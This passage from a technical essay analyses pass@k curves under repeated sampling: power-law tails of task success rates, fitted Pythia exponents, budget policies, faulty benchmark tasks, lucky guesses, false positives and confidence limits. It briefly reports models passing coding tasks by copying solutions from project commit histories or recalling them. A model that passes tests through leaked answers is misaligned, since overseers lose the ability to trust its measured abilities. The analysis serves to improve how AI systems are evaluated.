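Benchmarks in this literature often have only 100 to 300 tasks. The table gives the expected counts for 128 tasks drawn from the worked example.

| Attempts (k) | Tasks with p below 1/k | Tasks still unsolved | Further tasks solved by doubling k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 56 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 32 | 29 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 14 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 7 | 1.4 |

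After 10,000 attempts at each of 128 tasks, the height of the curve depends on about eight tasks. Another 128 tasks from the same population could easily include five or eleven such tasks. Even if researchers knew every success rate exactly, the slope between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts would also vary from one set of 128 tasks to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 around a true value of 0.30. Reducing this uncertainty requires more tasks, rather than more attempts at the same ones.

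Real data include a more extreme case. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* examined the attempts that Brown and colleagues had released, including those by Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 127 GSM8K problems. The model solved one problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than 20% of attempts. From about 40 attempts onwards, almost all of the failure share therefore comes from that one problem, and it falls exponentially at a rate set by that problem's success rate. At k = 1,000 the failure share is about 0.002, but given the usual margin of error on a count of 13, it could be anywhere from about 0.0009 to 0.004.

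The same model's results on CodeContests show the opposite pattern. It failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 problems. If we treat its success rates on those problems as zero, the failure share at k = 1,000 is 0.713, including 0.621 from these problems, and the curve levels off at 0.621 as k increases. But a problem with a success rate of one in a million would also usually produce no successes in 10,000 attempts, so we can't tell from these counts whether the curve really levels off there.

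On any real benchmark, the failure share is an average of finitely many exponentials, one for each task. This average can come close to a power law over a middle range of k, though it is never exactly one. The range begins once the model has solved most of the tasks whose success rates lie above the power-law part of the distribution. It ends when too few tasks have success rates near 1/k to keep the curve smooth.

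The curve becomes irregular long before its final exponential bend because few tasks have very low success rates. In the worked example with 128 tasks, about four have success rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, two between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and one between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. At 100,000 attempts, the band from 0.1/k to 3/k contains three or four tasks, and the slope depends on where in the band they fall.

### Do the published exponents describe the tail?

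The theorems describe the limit of near-complete success, which the published Pythia fits do not reach. The next table compares each fitted b with the steepness of the failure share at 10,000 attempts and shows how far each fit is from 90% success. These figures are calculated from the constants that Schaeffer and colleagues published, but they did not report the figures themselves. The last column extends the fits far beyond the data.

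| Model | Fitted b | Steepness of the failure share at k = 10,000 | Attempts needed for 90% success, according to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.194 | 0.09 | 5 billion |
| Pythia 160M | 0.280 | 0.22 | 2.6 million |
| Pythia 410M | 0.286 | 0.23 | 1.0 million |
| Pythia 1B | 0.315 | 0.27 | 280,000 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.336 | 0.31 | 54,000 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.348 | 0.32 | 41,000 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.370 | 0.35 | 20,000 |

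None of the fits reaches 90% within the 10,000 attempts that Brown and colleagues made. If −log(pass@k) followed the fitted power law indefinitely, the failure share would steepen until its exponent matched b. For the 70M model, that would happen only after billions more attempts than they made.

The fits also fail at small numbers of attempts. A second independent attempt can at most double the average success rate, but in all seven fits the rate rises by a factor of between 2.3 and 3.2. The fitted curves climb faster than independent attempts allow up to somewhere between 3 and 10 attempts, depending on the model. This doesn't matter if the formula only summarises the middle of the curve, but a fit that includes the first few points partly reflects something other than a tail.

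A hypothetical case shows how much this can matter. Take the worked example and multiply every success rate by the same factor, so that the highest possible rate is 0.1, 0.01 or less. The tail exponent remains exactly 0.30. On a logarithmic axis, the scaled curves are almost exact copies of each other shifted sideways. A straight line through the values of −log(pass@k) at 1 and 10,000 attempts nevertheless has a different slope each time:

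| Highest success rate | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10,000 | Apparent exponent | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 94% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 89% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.23% | 77% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.023% | 55% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0023% | 18% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The apparent exponents range from 0.20 to 0.37, close to the range of 0.19 to 0.37 fitted for the Pythia models. A rising b across the model family is therefore compatible with a constant tail exponent. It is also compatible with Brown and colleagues' observation that the curves within a family look like shifted copies, which seemed to conflict with the fits. The match is loose, because Pythia-160M, with a measured average pass@1 of 0.27%, solved 57% of the problems in 10,000 attempts, while the example with a similar pass@1 reaches 77%. The Pythia curves are probably not exact copies of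 one another, but how their tails differ cannot be determined from the fitted exponents alone.

The published literature does discuss the general problem. Schaeffer and colleagues remark that the scaling of −log(pass@k) only becomes clear at large k. Kazdan and colleagues go further and list this among their reasons for distrusting exponents from straight-line fits. Their example is a failure share with two terms,

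1 − pass@k = A/k^α + B/k^β,

where A is much larger than B but α is also larger than β. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k, so an experiment with few attempts measures α even though the tail exponent is β.

For instance, with A = 0.8, α = 0.7, B = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the terms are equal at 256 attempts. A straight line through the failure shares at 1 and 100 attempts has a slope of −0.61, three times as steep as the tail. A benchmark could behave like this if a small group of tasks were much harder than the rest.

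### What the hardest tasks cost

If the failure share after k attempts falls as k^(−b), the mean number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite when b is 1 or less. The mean equals the sum of the failure shares after each number of attempts, starting from 0, because the model makes attempt k + 1 only if the first k have failed. The sum over the first K terms grows without limit, like K^(1−b) when b is below 1 and like log K when b equals 1.

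*More Bang for the Buck* also derives the constant in the power law for the number of tasks solved when the model keeps attempting each task until it succeeds, then moves to the next. In the worked example, this policy solves about 0.96·t^0.3 tasks in t attempts, or about 60 in a million attempts. With an unlimited supply of tasks and one attempt at each, a million attempts would solve about 230,000.

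The number of tasks solved by working through them one by one is also unpredictable. When b is above 1, the standard deviation of this number becomes small relative to the mean as the budget grows. When b is below 1, their ratio settles at a constant, about 0.9 for b = 0.3. A run of a million attempts could easily solve 10 tasks or 120, depending on how early it reaches a nearly impossible one.

Cycling through the unsolved tasks, with one attempt at each per round, restores growth in proportion to the budget, but a real benchmark runs out of fresh tasks after one round. For a pool of N tasks, n rounds solve N times pass@n tasks on average, and they cost N times the sum of the failure shares from 0 to n − 1 attempts. Applied to 128 tasks from the worked example, these formulas give:

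| Rounds | Total attempts | Tasks solved | Attempts per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 30 | 4 |
| 10 | 780 | 72 | 15 |
| 100 | 4,100 | 99 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20,600 | 114 | 1,150 |
| 10,000 | 103,500 | 121 | 11,500 |

Each figure in the last column covers the interval since the previous row. Cycling through the tasks solves the easy ones first and postpones the hard ones, which still need just as many attempts. Solving every task therefore takes the same expected number of attempts in either order.

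*More Bang for the Buck* tests the method on several benchmarks. The researchers recorded whether each attempt succeeded, then replayed the records in random order under both policies. In the table, "one by one" means continuing to attempt a problem until the model solves it or the recorded attempts run out. A budget of one attempt per problem means that the total number of attempts equals the number of problems.

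| Benchmark and model | Average budget per problem | Solved one by one | Solved by cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 attempt | 9.3% | 63.7% |
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 5 attempts | 39.8% | 88.4% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 attempt | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 attempts | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B | 1 attempt | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B | 5 attempts | 97.5% | 97.5% |

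On GSM8K, the 70B model does better than the 8B model on a first attempt but solves fewer problems when it works through them one by one with the smaller budget. The likely reason is a few dozen very hard problems. In up to 100 recorded attempts per problem, the 70B model failed to solve 2.5% of the problems (about 33), compared with 1.0% (about 13) for the 8B model. At 100 attempts each, these unsolved problems take up nearly two thirds of all the 70B model's attempts and a third of the 8B model's.

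For SWE-bench Lite, the group reused Brown and colleagues' 250 recorded attempts per issue. They left out 34 of the 300 issues because the unit tests could give different results for the same answer. To solve 5% of the remaining 266 issues, working one by one took 3,340 attempts and cycling took 95. To solve 25%, working one by one took 16,165 attempts and cycling took 922. Across the targets they tried, working one by one took 17 to 36 times as many attempts as cycling, and the ratio was smallest at the highest target.

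That saving depends heavily on the baseline. Working through the issues one by one used all 250 attempts on each issue the model never solved, which few people would do. *More Bang for the Buck* describes the savings as lower bounds because a policy that never gave up would waste even more attempts, but the saving would be smaller compared with someone who gives up early. The group's test of longer turns on HumanEval also suggests this. With an average budget of five attempts per problem, most of the benefit came from not staying long with any one problem. The 8B model solved 88.2% of problems when it switched after every attempt, 87.3% with two attempts per turn, 83.6% with four and 52.2% with eight.

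The limit on recorded attempts also hides the predicted growth of solved tasks as a power of the budget. On SWE-bench Lite, the fitted tail exponent is 0.12, so when issues are solved one by one, doubling the number solved should eventually take about 300 times as many attempts. In the replayed data it takes about twice as many, because each issue is limited to 250 attempts. The experiments therefore confirm that cycling saves attempts, but the predicted power-law growth rests on the mathematics and on the assumption that the tail continues.

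Counting attempts can understate how much computation hard tasks take, because a model may also write more on each attempt at them. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning, cycling reduced the number of attempts needed on HumanEval by a factor of about 2.4 and the amount of generated text by a factor of about 4.

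## Where do the very low success rates come from, and are they real?

If a model passes a task once in 10,000 attempts, the task may be almost beyond the model, the tests may reject nearly every correct program, or the model may have guessed the answer. The success rate is the same in each case, and so is its effect on the average curve. Some left tails reflect real difficulty, and others partly reflect scoring mistakes.

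### Benchmark design and selective attention

Schaeffer and colleagues end their paper with two conjectures about why success rates have power-law left tails, but test neither. One is that benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks of varied difficulty and avoid those that are too easy or too hard. The other is selection bias, in which data that show a striking pattern, such as a power law, attract more interest from researchers.

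Benchmark design explains why success rates differ between tasks, but many kinds of variation would not produce a power law. Leaving out the hardest tasks would even shorten the left tail. The conjecture is more plausible when the model is much weaker than the people or systems the designers had in mind. For a model with 160 million parameters, nearly every competition problem is very hard, and two problems that a designer considers similar may differ in success rate by a factor of a hundred.

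Selection bias could explain why the literature contains so many power laws, but not why any particular benchmark produces one. Researchers have also published exceptions, such as the poor fit on MiniF2F-MATH and the Llama curve that fell faster than a power law.

### Tasks with many steps

A more specific explanation is that the chance of failure accumulates over tasks with several steps. Suppose a task needs L steps, the model gets each step right independently with probability q, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. Then the success rate is p = q^L. Each extra step multiplies p by q, so moderate differences in length produce very large differences in success rate.

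Now suppose that lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that the fraction of tasks longer than t steps is e^(−t/m). The success rate is below some small value x exactly when

L > ln(1/x) / ln(1/q).

Putting this length into the exponential distribution gives

fraction of tasks with p below x = exp(−ln(1/x) / (m·ln(1/q))) = x^b, where b = 1/(m·ln(1/q)).

This is a power-law left tail with exponent b. With a mean of 10 steps and q = 0.8, b is about 0.45. The worked example has the same form with b = 0.3, which a mean of 15 steps would produce at the same q.

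| Success rate per step (q) | p for a 10-step task | p for a 30-step task | b, if tasks have 10 steps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | about one in a billion | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.00002 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 1.95 |

Real tasks have a whole number of steps, but this changes little. The earlier hypothetical benchmark, where half of the tasks have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01 and so on, is an example. Each step succeeds one time in ten, half of the tasks need one step, and a quarter need two.

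The argument is well known outside AI. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) describes it as a combination of exponentials. If a quantity has an exponential distribution, anything that grows or shrinks exponentially with it follows a power law. For example, when a monkey types at random, the number of possible words grows exponentially with word length while the frequency of each word falls exponentially, so word frequencies follow a power law.

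This result depends largely on task lengths being exponentially distributed. If lengths follow a bell curve, success rates are roughly log-normal and the curve keeps steepening. If no task has more than some maximum number of steps, success rates have a floor and the curve eventually becomes exponential. If long tasks are much more common than under an exponential distribution, so that the fraction longer than t falls as a power of t, the failure share falls only as a power of log k, which is slower than any power law in k.

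Two sources in this literature use the idea of steps without testing how lengths are distributed. Levi uses it only to motivate his beta distribution. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) offers p = q^L as a crude model in a footnote. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. In the footnote's example, a model that gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time needs 709 attempts to have an even chance of solving it.

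Comparing two models on the same tasks would test the mechanism. If a larger model raises q from 0.64 to 0.8, each success rate rises to its square root, so 0.01 becomes 0.1 and 0.0001 becomes 0.01. The hardest tasks improve by the largest factor, and the tail exponent doubles. Brown and colleagues instead saw that curves within a model family looked like copies of each other shifted sideways, as they would if every small success rate rose by about the same factor. That counts against the simplest version of the mechanism. However, they judged the similarity from overlaid plots, and the Pythia exponents are too uncertain to resolve the question.

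The simplest version, a chain of independent steps, also leaves out that a model may notice and correct a mistake, or find a shorter route. And some tasks have very low success rates because the model lacks one thing it needs, even if the task takes few steps. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models solved nothing on CodeContests because their training data contained less code. On FrontierMath, 14 of the 290 problems had been solved only by ChatGPT Agent, the one system in Epoch AI's comparison that could search the web. Epoch AI thinks web search is the likely reason, because some of the problems require adapting obscure knowledge.

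### Benchmarks without the easy questions

Some benchmark designers discard questions that current models answer correctly. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions. If the same model is used for filtering and later testing, the effect on the left tail is easy to calculate. Keeping only questions that the model fails r times in a row multiplies the density of success rates p by (1 − p)^r and then rescales it.

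In the worked example with b = 0.3, keeping only questions with five failed attempts out of five removes 47% of the set. The average success rate falls from 23% to 4.8%, and the fraction of questions with success rates below 0.001 rises from 13% to 24%. But the exponent stays at 0.3, because (1 − p)^r is close to 1 when p is close to zero. Filtering gives the left tail more weight, but it cannot create a power-law tail in a distribution that lacks one.

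The calculation applies to other models to the extent that they find the same questions hard, and on FrontierMath they mostly do. Epoch AI divided its collection of runs into six groups by model or source. Of the 165 problems solved in any run, 140 were solved in at least two groups.

Filtering also concentrates faulty questions, because a question with a wrong answer key usually survives. If 5% of the candidate questions are unsolvable and the filter removes 90% of the sound ones, about a third of the remaining questions are unsolvable.

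### Broken tasks

Impossible tasks, with p = 0, eventually make the curve level off. Even a small fraction of them can distort it well before then. Replacing 10% of the tasks in the worked example with impossible ones gives these figures:

| Attempts (k) | Failure share, all tasks sound | Failure share, 10% impossible | Steepness since the previous row, 10% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.50 | |
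| 100 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

A straight line through the first and last of these points would give an exponent of 0.17, but the sound tasks have an exponent of 0.30.

A single wrong answer in the key can matter just as much when a model is strong. Brown and colleagues found that one of their 128 GSM8K problems had such an error. It was the only problem for which Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts. Including it raises the model's failure share after 1,000 attempts from about 0.002 to about 0.01.

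Several recent audits suggest that faulty tasks are common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concerns a set of 500 software repair tasks that engineers had already screened for faults in 2024. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and picked out the 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers then reviewed each of these. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

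- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the description did not mention.
- Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit may include more. Most of o3's low success rates on this benchmark were therefore at least partly an artefact of faulty tasks.

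OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

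Three of the four main faults make a task harder to pass than it should be: tests that are too strict, instructions that omit a requirement, and instructions that mislead. The fourth, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, makes a task easier because incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the figure from the review with agents was 4.1%.

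A broken task can still be passable. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen to 80.3%. If every broken task had p = 0, a perfect model would score at most 72.6% by the lower count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers' count. The best model must therefore have passed at least 28% of its attempts at the broken tasks by the lower count, or 42% by the engineers' count. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%.

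Weak tests account for some of these passes, and knowledge of the original solution may account for others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly request. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A broken task can have p near 0 for one model and near 1 for another that had access to the answer.

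Mathematics benchmarks have similar faults. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in the main set, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in the hardest set, Tier 4. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and adds that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. The rise in scores is evidence that the errors had lowered success rates.

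Epoch AI did not publish a breakdown by type of error, but it had described a few cases earlier. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two from January 2026. In one, the grading program was wrong, and regrading the old answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, and when Epoch AI reran the stronger models on the corrected statement, two solved it. A public sample problem was also misstated, and several models had been correctly answering the problem as written. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes another public problem, whose statement contained a meaningless formula.

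These errors bear on one of the clearest published examples of a curve that levels off. In October 2025, before the correction, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath problems 32 times:

| Attempts (k) | Problems solved | Failure share | Reduction from doubling k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 0.707 | |
| 2 | 101 | 0.652 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 114 | 0.607 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 123 | 0.576 | 5.1% |
| 16 | 130 | 0.552 | 4.2% |
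| 32 | 134 | 0.538 | 2.5% |

These reductions would stay constant under a power law. Epoch AI guessed that the share of solved problems would level off below 50%. To check, it randomly chose ten problems that no model had solved in any run and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none. With only ten problems, that result is compatible with up to about a quarter of such problems being solvable in 100 more attempts, and Epoch AI notes that the experiment cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a small one.

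At the time, Epoch AI assumed that at most 10% of the problems were faulty. The later correction covered 43% of the main set, while GPT-5 had left 54% unsolved. Faulty problems could account for much of the plateau, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how many of the unsolved problems were later corrected. Some of the unsolved problems were surely just too hard for GPT-5.

Technical limits can also produce a success rate of zero. GPT-5 reached its usual limit of 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text in which a model reads and writes) on 3% of the FrontierMath problems. A problem that always needs more than the limit has p = 0 under that limit, even if the model could solve it with more tokens. Connection failures have the same effect when they count as wrong answers. In one evaluation of a Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, 21 of 290 problems counted as incorrect because the connection to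 the model still failed after at least ten retries.

### Tests that reject most correct solutions

Some tasks can be solved, but their tests reject some correct solutions. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the data set lists as correct. Of the 122 problems with Python solutions, 35 had at least one listed solution that failed. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, a program generated test inputs by altering existing ones and broke the problem's rules, for instance by using zero where the description specifies a positive number.

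A model then has to find a correct solution that also happens to produce the expected output. If it writes a correct program in 20% of attempts, but only one in a hundred correct programs passes, the measured success rate is 0.002. The task looks very hard and takes many attempts to pass, like a task in a real left tail.

SWE-bench Lite has a related fault. For 11.3% of its problems, the same tests sometimes gave different results on the same solution. In two cases, the task involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a solution that did not sort the items passed on some runs and failed on others. Brown and colleagues repeated their analysis without the unreliable problems and got similar results, so this fault does not explain the overall gain from repeated attempts on that benchmark.

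### Lucky guesses

Guessing can make tasks look solvable when the model can't solve them. On a question with four answer options, ten random guesses have a 94% chance of including the correct answer. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the model guesses uniformly at random, the chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and practically 100% after 10,000. Epoch AI considers repeated sampling meaningful on FrontierMath only because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which are hard to guess.

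If every task's answer is equally easy to guess, guessing keeps every task's success rate at or above the guessing rate. The curve then falls exponentially once k is well above one divided by that rate. But some answers are much easier to guess than others, and this variation can produce a power law by itself.

Take a guesser that ignores the question. Answer number i is correct for a fraction θᵢ of the tasks, and the guesser gives it with the same probability θᵢ. The failure share after k guesses is then

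Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^k.

Levi quotes the same sum from Hutter's work on learning curves, where k is the number of training examples. If θᵢ is proportional to i^(−1−a), the sum falls as k^(−a/(1 + a)). Levi gives the exponent as 1/(1 + a), which is correct only for a = 1. With a = 0.5, the guesser's exponent is 1/3. The guesser would get 18% of the tasks right with one guess and 91% within 1,000 guesses, using only how often each answer occurs.

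Real models are not such well-informed guessers, but the example shows that an exponent of about 0.3 doesn't prove that the questions vary in real difficulty. It also casts doubt on the success rates of the smallest models. Many MATH answers are short numbers or simple expressions, so guessing may account for part of Pythia-160M's success there. Researchers could estimate how much guessing contributes by scoring the recorded answers to each question against the correct answer to a different question. Any that still match would do so because they are common answers in general.

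### False positives

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan study what happens when a model keeps trying until an imperfect verifier accepts an attempt. Proof checkers are close to perfect, but unit tests and language-model judges sometimes accept wrong solutions.

Suppose the verifier accepts each attempt with probability t when counting only correct attempts, and with probability f when counting only wrong ones, so that the measured success rate is t + f. The first accepted attempt is then correct with probability t/(t + f). If f = 0.01, this probability is 98% when t = 0.5 and 83% when t = 0.05, but only 9% when t = 0.001. Extra attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts one, but they don't make the first accepted attempt more likely to be correct.

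Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks whose tests are known to miss some errors. They found that weaker models had higher rates of false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass the tests. As a result, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not always match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model with one attempt, even though the weak model's measured pass@k kept rising.

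False positives affect the hardest tasks most, and they tend to hide the left tail. A task with a true success rate of t = 0 and a false-positive rate of f = 0.001 has a 63% chance of counting as solved after 1,000 attempts. If enough impossible tasks have false positives, a curve that should level off keeps falling.

Brown and colleagues checked for a similar problem by hand. On GSM8K, an attempt counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, whatever the reasoning, so they read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had ended in the accepted answer, three for each of 35 problems.

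| Success rate on the problem | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning was sound in over 90% of the solutions, and Brown and colleagues conclude that this holds even for problems the model rarely solves. But the evidence for the rarest successes is thin. Excluding the problem with the wrong answer key, the group with the lowest success rates contains 12 solutions to four problems. One of the 12 was faulty, which is compatible with a true rate of faulty solutions of up to about 38%. The group also includes all problems with success rates up to 10%, while the far end of a curve depends on tasks with rates of one in a thousand or less. GSM8K is also easy for this model, so we can't infer from this check whether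 Pythia-160M's successes on MATH involved sound reasoning.

A stricter measure counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced one in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* to test whether a base model's high pass@k on mathematics reflected real ability. They used another language model to judge the reasoning. This removes many lucky answers, but the judge can make mistakes. Suppose a model guesses a task's answer through faulty reasoning once in 100 attempts. If the judge wrongly approves one faulty solution in 20, the task still has a measured success rate of 1 in 2,000, and it would almost certainly count as solved within 10,000 attempts.

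### When attempts are not independent

The formulas so far assume independent attempts with a fixed p, but they still hold with some variation in p. For example, if p varies because each attempt uses a freshly chosen prompt, the chance of failing k times is still (1 − p̄)^k, where p̄ is the average success rate over the prompts.

The result is different if p varies between runs but stays the same within a run. Suppose the task requires a software tool that is unavailable in half of all runs, and p is 0.02 when the tool works. The average success rate is then 0.01. The probability that a thousand attempts all fail is about 0.00004 if each attempt is in a separate run, but about 0.5 if they are all in the same run.

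In general, the chance of failing all k attempts within a run is the average of (1 − p)^k over runs, which is never lower than (1 − p̄)^k. If p varies between runs as success rates vary between tasks in the worked example, even a single task shows a power law. A benchmark curve could then have a long tail even if all its tasks are equally hard on average.

Researchers would have to record which run each success came from to detect this, because the standard estimator uses only total counts. If 100 successes come from ten runs of 1,000 independent attempts each, nearly all the runs should have between 4 and 16 successes. Several runs with no successes would suggest that something changed between runs.

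Levi's model of correlated attempts would also produce a long tail, even if the tasks did not differ. He tested his formulas on a small image-generating model he had trained on pictures of clothing. An attempt succeeded if the model reproduced a training picture closely enough. He reports that the curves agreed with his predictions, but a result from such a simple system is weak evidence about whether a language model's attempts are correlated.

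Dependence between attempts can also help. Brown and colleagues suggest giving the model feedback from earlier attempts, which could raise p with each attempt and make a task's failure probability fall faster than exponentially. They also mention AlphaCode, a competitive programming system that varies the descriptive tags in the prompt so that one unlucky wording doesn't affect every attempt.

### How to tell the sources apart

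Several of these sources can produce almost the same average curve, so the evidence has to come mainly from individual tasks.

| Source of low success rates | Average failure curve on logarithmic axes | What to look for in individual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps, with exponentially distributed lengths | Straight at large k | log p falls in proportion to the number of steps |
| Removal of easy questions | Flatter at first, then the same slope as without filtering | Few tasks with high p, many near zero |
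| Impossible tasks | Levels off above zero | No successes for any model, and errors in the task or its key |
| Tests that reject most correct solutions | Keeps falling slowly | Reviewers find correct solutions among the failures |
| Lucky guesses | Falls further than the model's ability warrants, sometimes as a power law | Accepted answers with unsound reasoning, and success with mismatched answer keys |
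| False positives | Falls further than the model's ability warrants | Accepted solutions fail stricter tests |
| Changes between runs | Depends on how the attempts are divided between runs | Successes bunched in some runs |

A task that every model fails may be broken or just very hard. A stronger model's success is useful evidence that a task is sound, but a model can also pass a faulty task by remembering details of its solution, as GPT-5.2's recollection of `edit_only` shows. To find out whether a task is sound, someone has to read the task, the tests and a sample of both failed and accepted attempts.

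The benchmarks in this literature are small enough that reading the unsolved tasks is manageable. With 128 tasks from the worked example, about 14 would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Checking those 14 would show whether the far end of the curve comes from faulty tasks. The tasks solved only once or twice also need checking, because a lucky guess or a weak test can make a task count as solved.

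## What can a limited number of attempts reveal about the tail?

Researchers can check whether an unsolved task is sound by reading it, but they can estimate how often the model would solve it only from the number of successes. That number is often zero for the tasks that determine the far end of the curve.

### A task with no successes

If a model fails a task in all n attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which the chance of that result, (1 − p)^n, drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

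p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 100 failures the limit is about 0.03, and after 10,000 it is 0.0003. The lower limit is always zero.

Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals extend the idea to other numbers of successes. They allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so the upper limit after 100 failures rises to 0.036. One success in 100 attempts gives an interval from 0.00025 to 0.054, with the upper limit more than 200 times the lower. Five successes give an interval from 0.016 to 0.113.

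A run of n failures therefore narrows the range of possible pass@k values considerably when k is well below n, but very little when k is well above it. If p is anywhere from 0 to 3/n, the task's pass@k is at most 26% for k = n/10, 95% for k = n, and practically 100% for k = 10n.

Pooling several tasks tightens the limit on their average success rate. If all n attempts at each of m tasks fail, the 95% upper limit on that average is 3/(mn), even if the tasks differ in difficulty. This holds only if the researchers chose the tasks before seeing the results. In the worked example with b = 0.3, about 29 of 128 tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts each. Treating those 29 as if they had been chosen in advance gives a limit of about 0.001, which is below their true average of about 0.003, because some of them went unsolved by chance.

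### Ten tasks and a thousand failures

Suppose researchers pick ten tasks in advance and the model fails all 100 attempts at each. The table shows how likely that result is under several assumptions, and what each assumption implies for the average pass@k of the ten tasks.

| True success rates | Probability of 1,000 failures | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
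| All 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| All 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.63 | ≈ 1 |
| One task 0.01, nine tasks 0 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.95 | ≈ 1 |

The result is only 2.7 times as likely if all ten tasks are impossible as if they all have p = 0.001, so it is weak evidence that they are impossible. If they are, the model would never solve any of them, but if they all have p = 0.001, it would solve practically all of them within 10,000 attempts. On a benchmark of 128 tasks, this difference would change the average pass@10,000 by 8 percentage points.

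The third and fourth rows have the same average success rate, 0.001, and the same chance of producing a thousand failures, but their pass@10,000 differs by a factor of ten. Even a tight limit on the average rate does not determine how the rate is spread over the tasks, and at large k the spread matters most.

More attempts can rule out lower success rates, but even lower ones remain possible. If all the tasks had a success rate of 0.001, 300 attempts per task would have only a 5% chance of producing no successes on any of them. Ruling out a shared rate of 0.0001 to the same standard takes 3,000 attempts per task.

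### Why n attempts determine only n moments

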